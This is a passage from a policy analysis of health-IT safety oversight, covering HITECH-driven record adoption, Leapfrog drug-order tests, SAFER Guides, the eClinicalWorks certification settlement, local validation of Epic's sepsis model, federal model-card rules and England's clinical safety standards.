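Better software or a general change in attitudes would have sped up adoption in both eligible and ineligible hospitals. To remove anything that affected both groups equally, the researchers subtracted the ineligible hospitals' change from the eligible hospitals' change. They credit the remaining difference, about 8 percentage points a year, to HITECH.

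This reading assumes that without the payments both groups would have sped up by the same amount, which nobody can test. Comparing yearly gains accounts for eligible hospitals being ahead in 2008 and already adopting faster, but not for the possibility that they were about to speed up anyway. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly. Eligible hospitals, 15% of which had electronic records by 2010, may have been closer to the quick phase than psychiatric hospitals, which had barely started. If so, the 8-point estimate is too high.

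In passages that Healthcare Innovation quotes, Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged that the ineligible hospitals had different patients, and that their study could not separate the effect of the payments from that of certification or of the regional centres that helped with adoption. They also suspected that the payments worked so well because many hospitals probably already had a record system in their long-term plans, and the money may have "simply moved it up on the priority list".

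An earlier estimate of HITECH's effect was smaller. David Dranove and colleagues, in a working paper that The Incidental Economist quotes, counted independent hospitals with at least one of two advanced functions, electronic ordering and electronic notes by doctors. The share rose from about 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and they estimated that it would have reached 67% without the Act. By that estimate, HITECH explains about a third of the rise, compared with more than half of the yearly gain after 2010 in Adler-Milstein and Jha's figures. The studies measured different things, and Dranove's figures stop in 2011, when the payments had barely begun. Both found that the payments sped up adoption, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

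Each extra adoption was also expensive. Eight percentage points a year for five years is 40 points, or about 1,700 of the eligible hospitals. The government had paid hospitals $20.9 billion by the end of 2015, so each extra adoption cost very roughly $12 million, largely because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway.

Some hospitals fell behind. Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management that excluding some hospitals from the payments had proved problematic, though she understood that Congress had a fixed sum to spend (*HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*). Small and rural hospitals, which did qualify, adopted more slowly than large urban ones, and gaps in the use of more advanced functions have persisted, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*.

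### Ordering dangerous drugs for invented patients

A hospital can have electronic records that still let a doctor prescribe penicillin to a patient whose allergy is on file. The best evidence on how well the software prevents such mistakes comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals on safety. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analyses ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

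A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its record system as if it had admitted them. A clinician who knows the system then orders drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of the dangerous ones come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The clinician notes whether the system shows a warning, blocks the order or does nothing, and Leapfrog's tool calculates a score. The designers also included harmless orders, so a hospital can't pass by switching on every alert. Most hospitals finish the test in two or three hours.

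Basic warnings check an order against simple information, such as a recorded allergy or the maximum single dose. Advanced warnings also need facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis or kidney function.

| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic warnings | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced warnings | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
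| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Hospitals were already good at allergy warnings in 2009 and had become very good at them by 2018. But in 2018 the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders overall, and two-thirds of those that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis.

Scores differed widely between hospitals with the same software. Classen and colleagues had to keep the suppliers anonymous, but hospitals using the most popular product averaged 67.4% over the whole period, while those using the second most popular averaged 54.5%. Even so, the choice of supplier explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Adding the hospital's size, location, ownership and other characteristics raised this to 14.6%. Some of the remaining variation is chance, but much of it probably comes from how each hospital set up and maintained its system.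 At least one hospital using each leading product had a perfect score, so the software alone rarely explained a low score.

This is a serious problem for certification, which mostly examines a product before any hospital has configured it. Hospitals may buy the record system from one company and the drug-safety tool from another, and have wide freedom in how they connect and adjust them. The programme required testing of certified products in real use, but according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, the evaluations after installation "were never effective".

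Hospitals choose whether to take the Leapfrog test, so careful ones are probably over-represented and the national picture may be worse than the results suggest. In 2009, 157 hospitals took the test, compared with 1,812 in 2018, so the two years' averages come from largely different hospitals. The test checks whether a warning appears, but a busy doctor may click past it. An earlier study found fewer preventable drug injuries in hospitals with higher scores, although hospitals that set up their warnings well may be careful in other ways too.

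The study also has no comparison with ineligible hospitals, unlike the research on adoption. Scores rose while HITECH was in force, but the study can't show how much of the rise HITECH caused.

### The SAFER Guides

The federal government did produce advice on using the software safely. In 2012 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs certification, commissioned the Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience, or SAFER, Guides. These are checklists for hospitals to assess their own records systems, covering practices such as keeping a backup for when the system fails, testing the system after a major upgrade, and making sure that doctors have the right patient's record open.

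The SAFER guides first came out in 2014, with 147 recommendations in eight guides and a ninth that collected the most important. In *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) describe cutting these to 88. They dropped a rule that a workstation should have only one patient's chart open at a time, after a randomised trial did not show that it reduced errors. The guides now include a recommendation on AI in clinical care.

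A team from across the hospital rates each practice on a five-point scale, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", and plans what to do next. The team can also tick a box if the supplier's software makes the practice impossible. Each recommendation has a grade for the evidence behind it, and the lowest grade is for practices that high-performing organisations follow but that neither rigorous research nor expert consensus supports.

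The guides were advisory until Medicare added them to the conditions of its incentive programme. In 2022 hospitals had to declare whether they had completed the self-assessment that year, but either answer was acceptable, according to *Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Security Risk Analysis Measure, SAFER Guides Measure*, a fact sheet from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. From 2024 the answer had to be "yes", according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Medicare Interoperability Deadlines and New Requirements for Hospitals* (2024). CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026) requires a "yes" for all eight of the 2025 guides, and hospitals that can't answer "yes" face the payment cut.

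### What a "yes" can prove

Hospitals declare only whether they completed the assessment. In its 2022 fact sheet, CMS said that hospitals did not have to confirm full implementation of the practices and that it would not score them on how many they had implemented. A hospital could truthfully answer "yes" after rating every practice "not implemented". Hospitals have to report the measure in 2027, but it still earns no points.

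Requiring hospitals to answer "yes" also made their answers less informative. When hospitals could answer "no" without losing money, the answers might have shown which ones had not done the work. Now nearly every hospital has to answer "yes", whatever its records system is like.

The requirement may still have improved safety. When Medicare adopted it, Hardeep Singh, who co-led the creation of the guides, said in Healthcare Innovation's *CMS Makes Annual SAFER Guides EHR Self-Assessment a Requirement* that it could empower organisations to address problems with their records. A team that works through the checklist will probably find something to fix. Hospitals also seem to have taken the requirement seriously. CHIME, which represents hospital IT executives, told Medicare that its members had spent millions of dollars and hours on the old guides, and asked for at least two years before the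 new ones became compulsory. CHIME was lobbying, but it would be unlikely to make this claim if its members had ticked the boxes without reading them.

Sittig and colleagues suggested that a hospital could turn its ratings into one percentage by averaging the midpoints of the bands it chose. Medicare could collect that number, but if payment depended on it, hospitals would have a reason to rate themselves generously. A Leapfrog score would be harder to inflate and takes an afternoon to produce, but it covers only drug orders. The guides also cover system failures and mistaken patient identity. Classen and colleagues suggested that policymakers build scores like Leapfrog's into payment programmes.

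### Sixteen drug codes

Certification ought to be more reliable than a hospital's own declaration because it involves an outside tester. But in 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health record software, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that the company had cheated the tester.

The certification criteria required the software to handle standard drug codes, which a proper system looks up in a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company typed the 16 codes it knew the test would use directly into its program. The department also alleged that the software did not always check reliably for drug interactions and kept an inaccurate log of what users did. Because doctors had claimed federal payments for using the certified product,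 the government argued that the company had caused them to submit false claims. The company settled, and no court decided whether it was liable.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the lawsuit under a law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. He received about $30 million. A lawyer for Delaney told Healthcare Dive that the government had never before held a records supplier accountable for failing federal safety and quality standards.

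A tester who picked codes at random from the full database would probably have caught the trick. Leapfrog's harmless orders and time limit serve a similar purpose, and its designers disqualify fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. Similarly, if England's education department publishes test questions for AI products used in schools, it would need to keep some back, or a supplier could prepare its chatbot for exactly the published ones.

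The settlement focused more on what happened after certification. For five years, eClinicalWorks had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated versions free, and pay an independent organisation to review its software quality. It also had to let customers move their data to a competitor without penalty. A doctor's practice could not have found the 16 codes by itself, but it could act on a warning or switch to another vendor.

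### Adoption first, safety later?

Adler-Milstein and Jha wrote that faster adoption was "a key first step toward digitizing the health care system", but that serious problems remained with data exchange and usability, Healthcare Dive reported. Jha wrote on Twitter that the hard part now was using the records to improve care, according to Fierce Healthcare.

There is a good case that the money paid to hospitals to adopt electronic records was not wasted. Software can't flag a dangerous order that a doctor writes on paper, and a hospital without electronic records would have no use for the Leapfrog test or the SAFER Guides. Scores on the Leapfrog test improved, and more than ten times as many hospitals took it in 2018 as in 2009.

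Adoption had to come first, but that did not justify delaying the checks for years afterwards. The Leapfrog test already existed when the payments began. In 2012 an Institute of Medicine report recommended that health organisations keep testing software in actual use, as other industries do. The government could have made payment conditional on each hospital taking the test and reporting its score, whatever the result. This might have slowed some small hospitals that were already struggling with the other conditions, but the test takes only an afternoon, which is little work compared with installing a records system. Instead, the conditions focused on processes such as collecting data and counting messages, which earned the programme a reputation for box-ticking.

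Federal pressure is now easing. In October 2026 ONC removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven to make certification easier (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC had proposed removing 34. Hospitals no longer have to make a declaration to Medicare about federal reviews of certified software, although CMS still encourages them to help when reviewers ask.

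Medicare's newer measures of harm support the precondition argument better than the Leapfrog scores do. From 2028 hospitals will have to use certified electronic records to report falls that injure patients and breathing failure after surgery. Unlike a certificate or a "yes", these figures describe what happened to patients, but they will not show whether the software contributed to the harm.

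## Predictive AI in United States hospitals: local checks, shared vendors

The HITECH Act paid American hospitals to adopt electronic records. Once most had done so, predictive AI could turn those records into risk scores, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis or of returning to hospital soon after discharge. Hospitals also use it to predict who will miss an appointment and to automate billing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in a federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records system in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% used models made by the supplier of that system.

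A hospital can switch on a model that hundreds of others already use, but it has to check whether the model works on its own patients.

### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

Sepsis, the body's damaging reaction to an infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis warning model. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

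Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital because patients and staff habits differ. Large referral hospitals treat complicated cases, and many of their patients develop sepsis days after arriving, which is harder to predict than sepsis that begins before admission. A model that relies on a blood test works poorly where the laboratory is slow, and one that uses antibiotic orders as a warning sign partly reflects what doctors already suspect.

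Even if the AUROC stays the same, alerts can become less useful where sepsis is rarer. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, every 1,000 patients produce about 38 correct alerts and 94 false ones, so 29% of alerts are correct. If only 1.8% develop it, there are about 11 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 10% are correct. Both sepsis rates come from hospitals, one in Oregon and one in Cleveland, in a study described below.

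### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model before anyone published a large independent test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

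At the threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A warning could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, but the model flagged such patients in just 7% of all sepsis cases.

One hospital's result could have been bad luck, but later results also varied. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version of the model in outside validations, and the bottom of that range is slightly worse than a coin toss. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the model was the same everywhere because its coefficients, the weights it gave each piece of information, were fixed.

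Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients, so the Michigan figures do not describe the current product. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What a local check involves

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of the second version. It covers 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems, and its method shows what a thorough local validation needs.

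The researchers identified sepsis cases using a standard clinical definition that combines signs of organ damage with orders for laboratory cultures and antibiotics. Each system then adjusted the model on its own historical records and began using it. The researchers collected the scores, discarded any that came after a patient already met the definition, and looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of cases. They also kept the old model running in the background to compare the two on the same patients.

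| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version was better than the first at every site, and its AUROC was roughly what Epic had reported from its own tests. Still, a hospital could not safely have copied another's settings. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

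The last row of the table shows a weakness that buyers might easily miss. Epic advises against using the scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, three in ten sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and before a blood count was available, so the model could not have given a reliable warning for them. That share depends on how quickly a hospital takes and processes blood, which a supplier can't know in advance.

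Most alerts were still false. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total considerably but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. A hospital therefore needs to check whether the model is accurate and decide who will respond to its alerts.

Wong and colleagues also found that the model's median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the model worked much worse after the researchers accounted for how common sepsis was in each group.

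The researchers did not design the study to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the alerts saved lives. The alerts could also have made the model look more accurate, because a doctor who responded to one by ordering a culture and antibiotics would have made the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. All four systems adjusted the model before using it, so a hospital that skips this step can't assume it will get similar results.

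Local adjustment limits how far hospitals can share an assessment. When every hospital ran the same fixed model, Michigan's test was evidence about the model other hospitals used. Once each hospital has its own adjusted version, a good result at Emory is weaker evidence about the version at a clinic in Montana. Adjusting a model probably makes it more accurate, but someone then has to check each version.

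### What hospitals say about their own checks

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. Two analyses of it are easy to confuse.

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. Eight months later, the federal brief reported that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested it for accuracy in 2024 and 74% for bias.

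These 2023 and 2024 figures count different things, so the gaps of 21 and 30 percentage points between them don't measure how much testing grew in a year. The 2024 figures include hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. The 2023 figures from Nong's team are close to the brief's figures for hospitals that tested all or most of them. The brief reports both measures for both years.

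| Hospitals with predictive AI that tested it on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |

On a like-for-like basis, the share of hospitals testing thoroughly rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias, while the share doing any testing hardly changed. The improvement therefore came mostly from hospitals that already tested some models and began to test more of them.

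The survey's first data on monitoring are for 2024. That year, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated or monitored at least a few models after putting them into use, and 58% had done so for all or most. Two-thirds had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive models.

Hospitals reported all of this themselves. The survey goes to each hospital's chief executive, and the person who knows most about its technology is supposed to answer. In 2024 only 51% of hospitals responded, down from 58% a year earlier. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national mix of hospitals by size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct the results if hospitals proud of their AI work were more likely to respond. 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested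 them for bias. The survey doesn't cover what the tests found or whether the hospital turned any models off.

### Independent hospitals fall further behind

Use of predictive AI varies widely between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 96% among hospitals with more than 400 beds and 50% among critical access hospitals, which are very small and usually remote.

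Among hospitals using predictive AI, system hospitals also tested more than independent ones, and the gap widened. The share testing all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% at system hospitals and went from 44% to 41% at independents. For bias, the share went from 46% to 62% at system hospitals and from 30% to 31% at independents.

Multiplying these shares by the shares that use predictive AI shows roughly where untested models are. The table is calculated from Chang and colleagues' figures.

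| Out of every 100 hospitals | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System hospitals that used models and tested all or most for accuracy | 53 | 65 |
| System hospitals that used models without testing most of them | 28 | 21 |
| Independent hospitals that used models and tested all or most for accuracy | 14 | 15 |
| Independent hospitals that used models without testing most of them | 17 | 22 |

In hospital systems, testing spread faster than the use of predictive AI. Among independent hospitals, most of the growth in use came without thorough testing. The sample of independent hospitals with predictive AI is small, perhaps 170 in 2024, so the apparent fall in their testing could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the rise in testing that took place in hospital systems.

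The survey's wording is probably part of the explanation. It asks what share of models have been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", so one test by a system's head office can count for all its hospitals. For-profit hospitals, most of which belong to chains, reported thorough testing rates of 85% for both accuracy and bias in 2023 and 83% for both in 2024. These matching figures suggest that a few head offices answered for many hospitals. Central testing is useful and a sensible way to share scarce staff, but the four-site sepsis study is a warning that a result averaged across a system can hide a hospital where the model works badly.

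Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients. Better-funded hospitals can build models for their own patients and test them in-house, and her team found that those that did were more likely to test for both accuracy and bias. Hospitals with fewer resources are therefore less likely to check their models locally, even though they have a greater need to.

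### The federal transparency rule

The federal government tried to help by making suppliers disclose more. It could reach nearly every hospital through its certification of records software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put the share of hospitals using certified products at more than 96%.

The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about it, a set often called a model card. The set covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks. These duties took effect in January 2025, after hospitals had answered the 2024 survey, so that year's rise in testing can't have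 come from having the cards, though hospitals may have been preparing for them.

A model card describes a product but does not test it on a hospital's patients. A card for Epic's first sepsis model might well have given Epic's own accuracy figures, which were much better than Michigan's. It would still have helped a hospital notice that the model relied on antibiotic orders, or that the training data came from patients unlike the hospital's own.

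In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the office in charge of certification, proposed removing the model card requirements completely. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to ONC about the plan in February, describing the requirements as a response to the spread of automated decision tools trained on health records. ONC finalized the removal in HTI-5, an October 2026 rule that also cut other certification criteria. The requirements remain in force until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

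According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. More generally, ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of electronic health records, welcomed the rule as a whole but did not mention the cards.

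Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the cards are mainly for the people who buy a tool, approve it and investigate when it goes wrong, rather than for busy clinicians. This seems the stronger argument, given how many hospitals told the survey that they had a committee to evaluate models. The office is right that a card nobody reads is useless, but low readership among clinicians is poor evidence of whether committees read the cards. Nonalgorithmic adds that the FDA doesn't review many of the decision tools built into records systems, which leaves the discrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

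From the end of December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its contract. A system with 40 hospitals can probably insist on getting it. An independent hospital with 30 beds has much less bargaining power, and its staff may not know what to ask for. The removal will probably hurt independent hospitals most, because the card was a substitute for expertise they don't have.

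Hospitals can also learn from how often staff overrule a model, if they keep a record. Such figures rarely become public. A campaign group had to sue for the records it published from Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorisation, the approval some treatments need before Medicare will pay. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

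### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025, while the federal government was preparing to withdraw, it published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and universities. The guidance's seven parts cover governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety incident reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

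It asks hospitals to do much of what the sepsis research recommends. They should ask the supplier how it tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled their own, and they should keep checking tools in use, especially those that affect clinical decisions. The part on incidents suggests confidential, voluntary reporting, so that a hospital can warn others about a problem without exposing itself to blame.

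The guidance is advisory, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. The two organisations said that practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. The Joint Commission has more influence than most bodies that issue advice, because hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they qualify for Medicare payments. If it made the guidance part of its accreditation standards, compliance would become close to mandatory. The guidance could then have the same weakness as Medicare's annual safety declaration, which hospitals can truthfully complete without fixing anything.

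The guidance also depends on suppliers answering hospitals' questions. Until late December, federal rules require certified suppliers to have many of the answers ready. After that, a small hospital that follows the guidance may ask a supplier how it tested a model and receive marketing material instead of an answer.

### Do suppliers spread the checks or only the tools?

Suppliers spread the tools. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the leading records supplier had predictive AI, compared with 50% of those using any other. The federal brief does not name the leading supplier, but Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) identify it as Epic in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

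Epic's customers are larger and richer than average, which would explain some of the difference. Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics in the 2025 survey and found that hospitals with Epic were still about 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI. Belonging to a hospital system added about 24 points. The choice of supplier therefore seems to matter in itself, although an unmeasured factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, could lead a hospital both to choose Epic and to use AI.

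The evidence that suppliers spread safety practice is weaker but not negligible. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 69% to 80% at those using Epic, the leading supplier, and stayed at just over half elsewhere. The share that tested all or most models for bias rose from 45% to 64% at Epic's customers and from 42% to 45% elsewhere. If Epic were spreading only tools, its customers' testing would probably have lagged behind, as it did at independent hospitals.

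The brief doesn't adjust these testing figures for other differences between hospitals, and many Epic customers belong to large systems, which test more anyway. Those systems' central data teams might account for the whole gap. The free software Epic published in 2024 to help hospitals test models on their own data can't explain much of the rise, because only part of that year's survey took place after its release.

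The sepsis model is more direct evidence of what a supplier can do. Epic built local adjustment into the second version, giving every hospital that installs it a safeguard that few could have designed themselves. But the improvement reached only the hospitals that switched, and nearly three years after its release more than 100 organisations had not. A supplier's mistake reaches every customer at once, as happened when hospitals across the country installed the first version, which relied on antibiotic orders. Most of them had no way to discover the problem until researchers at a few universities investigated.

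Generative AI is now spreading much faster than predictive models did. In the 2025 survey, 77% of hospitals used it, up from 32% a year earlier, most commonly as software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In the same survey, 66% or 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, depending on the calculation. The new study counted "don't know" answers as not using AI, while the older one left them out, so these figures do not mean that use fell from 71%.

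The usual checks don't suit generative AI well. A hospital can test a sepsis score against what later happened to thousands of patients, but to test a drafted note, someone has to compare it with what the doctor and patient said. Hospitals also depend less on their records supplier for generative AI. Of the hospitals using it, 85% had tools from other companies and 61% had tools from the records supplier, so testing software built into the records system would miss many of these tools.

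## England's health service: national safety standards, local deployment

American hospitals buy their own records systems, and the federal government influences them mainly through payments and certification. In England, by contrast, ministers once bought records systems for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. That programme collapsed in 2011, and hospitals now choose most of their own software. The law still requires each hospital to assess a product's risks before using it, and a 2025 study counted how often hospitals had the paperwork to show they had done so.

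### The National Programme for IT

The government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, mainly to give every patient in England an electronic care record that staff could open wherever the patient was treated. The Department of Health divided the country into five areas and signed contracts with large technology companies to install the systems. Hospitals had to use the products, but the department was the customer.

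Accenture gave up its contracts in 2006, and Fujitsu's contract, which covered the south, ended in 2008. CSC, by then responsible for the north, the Midlands and the east, installed many interim systems because the software it had promised was not ready. In May 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, put the programme's expected cost at £11.4 billion. It judged that the £2.7 billion already spent on care records systems had not been value for money, because the companies had delivered fewer systems than planned, years late and with fewer functions. It saw no grounds for confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be better spent. The government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme.

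Parts of the programme worked. It built a national network and gave every acute hospital a digital store for X-rays and scans. Hospitals need much the same thing from a network, but a records system has to fit the way each hospital runs its clinics and wards, and the department had underestimated how much hospitals differ.

The failure of England's programme is stronger evidence against central control than South Korea's textbook requirement, because the programme ran for nine years and the requirement lapsed before the first lesson. But it is evidence about buying a product for everyone. The government kept the safety method that developed alongside the programme, and the first versions of today's two safety standards date from 2009.

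### What the two standards require

The safety standard DCB0129 binds the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 binds the organisation that deploys it. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover AI tools because they apply to any product that provides electronic information for health or social care purposes.

The manufacturer assesses and documents the risks of its product. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a health organisation can ask for these documents and the manufacturer should supply them. The manufacturer's assessment can serve hundreds of hospitals, but each organisation must then do its own assessment of the product in the place where its staff will use it.

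The AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice site for people who develop or adopt these tools, groups the deployer's duties under governance, risk management and staff competence. A clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician with training in digital safety, leads the work. The main products are a hazard log, a safety case and a report. The hazard log lists what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient, how likely it is, and what the organisation is doing about it. The safety case is the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which the officer summarises in the report.

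Suppose a GP practice wants software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. One hazard is that the draft leaves out a patient's remark that a medicine once gave her a rash, and another doctor later prescribes that medicine. The cause might be background noise, or an accent that the software handles poorly. The practice could estimate the likelihood by comparing a sample of drafts with what patients said. It might then require the GP to read each draft before saving it and to enter allergies separately in the patient's record. The safety officer rates the remaining risk, and the practice decides whether to accept it.

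The manufacturer could have listed the missing allergy as a hazard, but it cannot know that this practice sees many patients through an interpreter, or that its GPs run 40 minutes late by the end of the morning. The GP's check is the main protection in this example, and it is weakest when the GP is running late.

The duty continues after launch. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) covers deployment, use, modification and decommissioning, so an update to the underlying AI model should send the safety officer back to the hazard log. (A trust is an NHS body that runs hospitals or other services.)

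For some suppliers, NHS England, the body that runs the health service, also checks the manufacturer's documents. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* sets out the process, which ends with a formal clinical authority to release the product. The documents have to be good enough for the organisations deploying the product to make their own informed risk assessment. Nobody checks centrally whether these local assessments take place.

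### How many tools had a safety case

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and two colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges public bodies to answer requests for information they hold. In early 2025 they wrote to 239 organisations, made up of the NHS trusts in England and the integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. The researchers asked how many health IT systems each organisation used, and how many had a safety case from the manufacturer, the organisation itself, both or neither.

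By June, 204 organisations had replied. The researchers challenged 36 that claimed exemptions, and 13 of those then gave answers. 178 organisations reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation using it. About 147 gave enough detail for the researchers to work out how many had complete assurance.

| Share of deployments | Both safety cases | Manufacturer's only | Deployer's only | Neither |
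|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trusts, except ambulance trusts | 16.7% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 71.3% |
| Ambulance trusts | 30.8% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 53.8% |
| Integrated care boards | 39.8% | 35.5% | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| All | 17.3% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 70.1% |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The boards did best, but they typically use only three systems, compared with 49 at the typical trust. Thirteen organisations said that all their tools had both safety cases, and 16 said that none did. The fully compliant trust with the most tools had 50.

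About a quarter of deployments had a manufacturer's safety case on file, and slightly fewer had a local one. The effort of assessing each tool is probably not the only obstacle, because a hospital only has to ask for the manufacturer's document, yet that was hardly more common than the local one. One organisation said it didn't request the document when buying, because suppliers should provide it by default, and that it kept no record. Others said they assessed old systems only after a serious incident or an upgrade, or that they had started the whole process in 2022.

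### How far to trust the 70%

These figures are self-reported, but the incentives differ from those in American surveys and declarations. A hospital loses money if it answers "no" when Medicare asks about its yearly safety self-assessment, whereas an NHS trust lost nothing by admitting that it had no safety cases. The organisations are therefore unlikely to have exaggerated their compliance, though their replies may well be muddled.

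Organisations differed in what they counted, with some trusts reporting three systems and others more than 1,000. In reply to what appears to be the study's request, Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) said it had 30 systems and no validated data on how many had both safety cases. Tavistock and Portman's *Clinical safety of health IT systems* reported five, one of which was still being deployed and would have both. Where a trust counted only its core clinical systems, the true gap is probably wider than reported.

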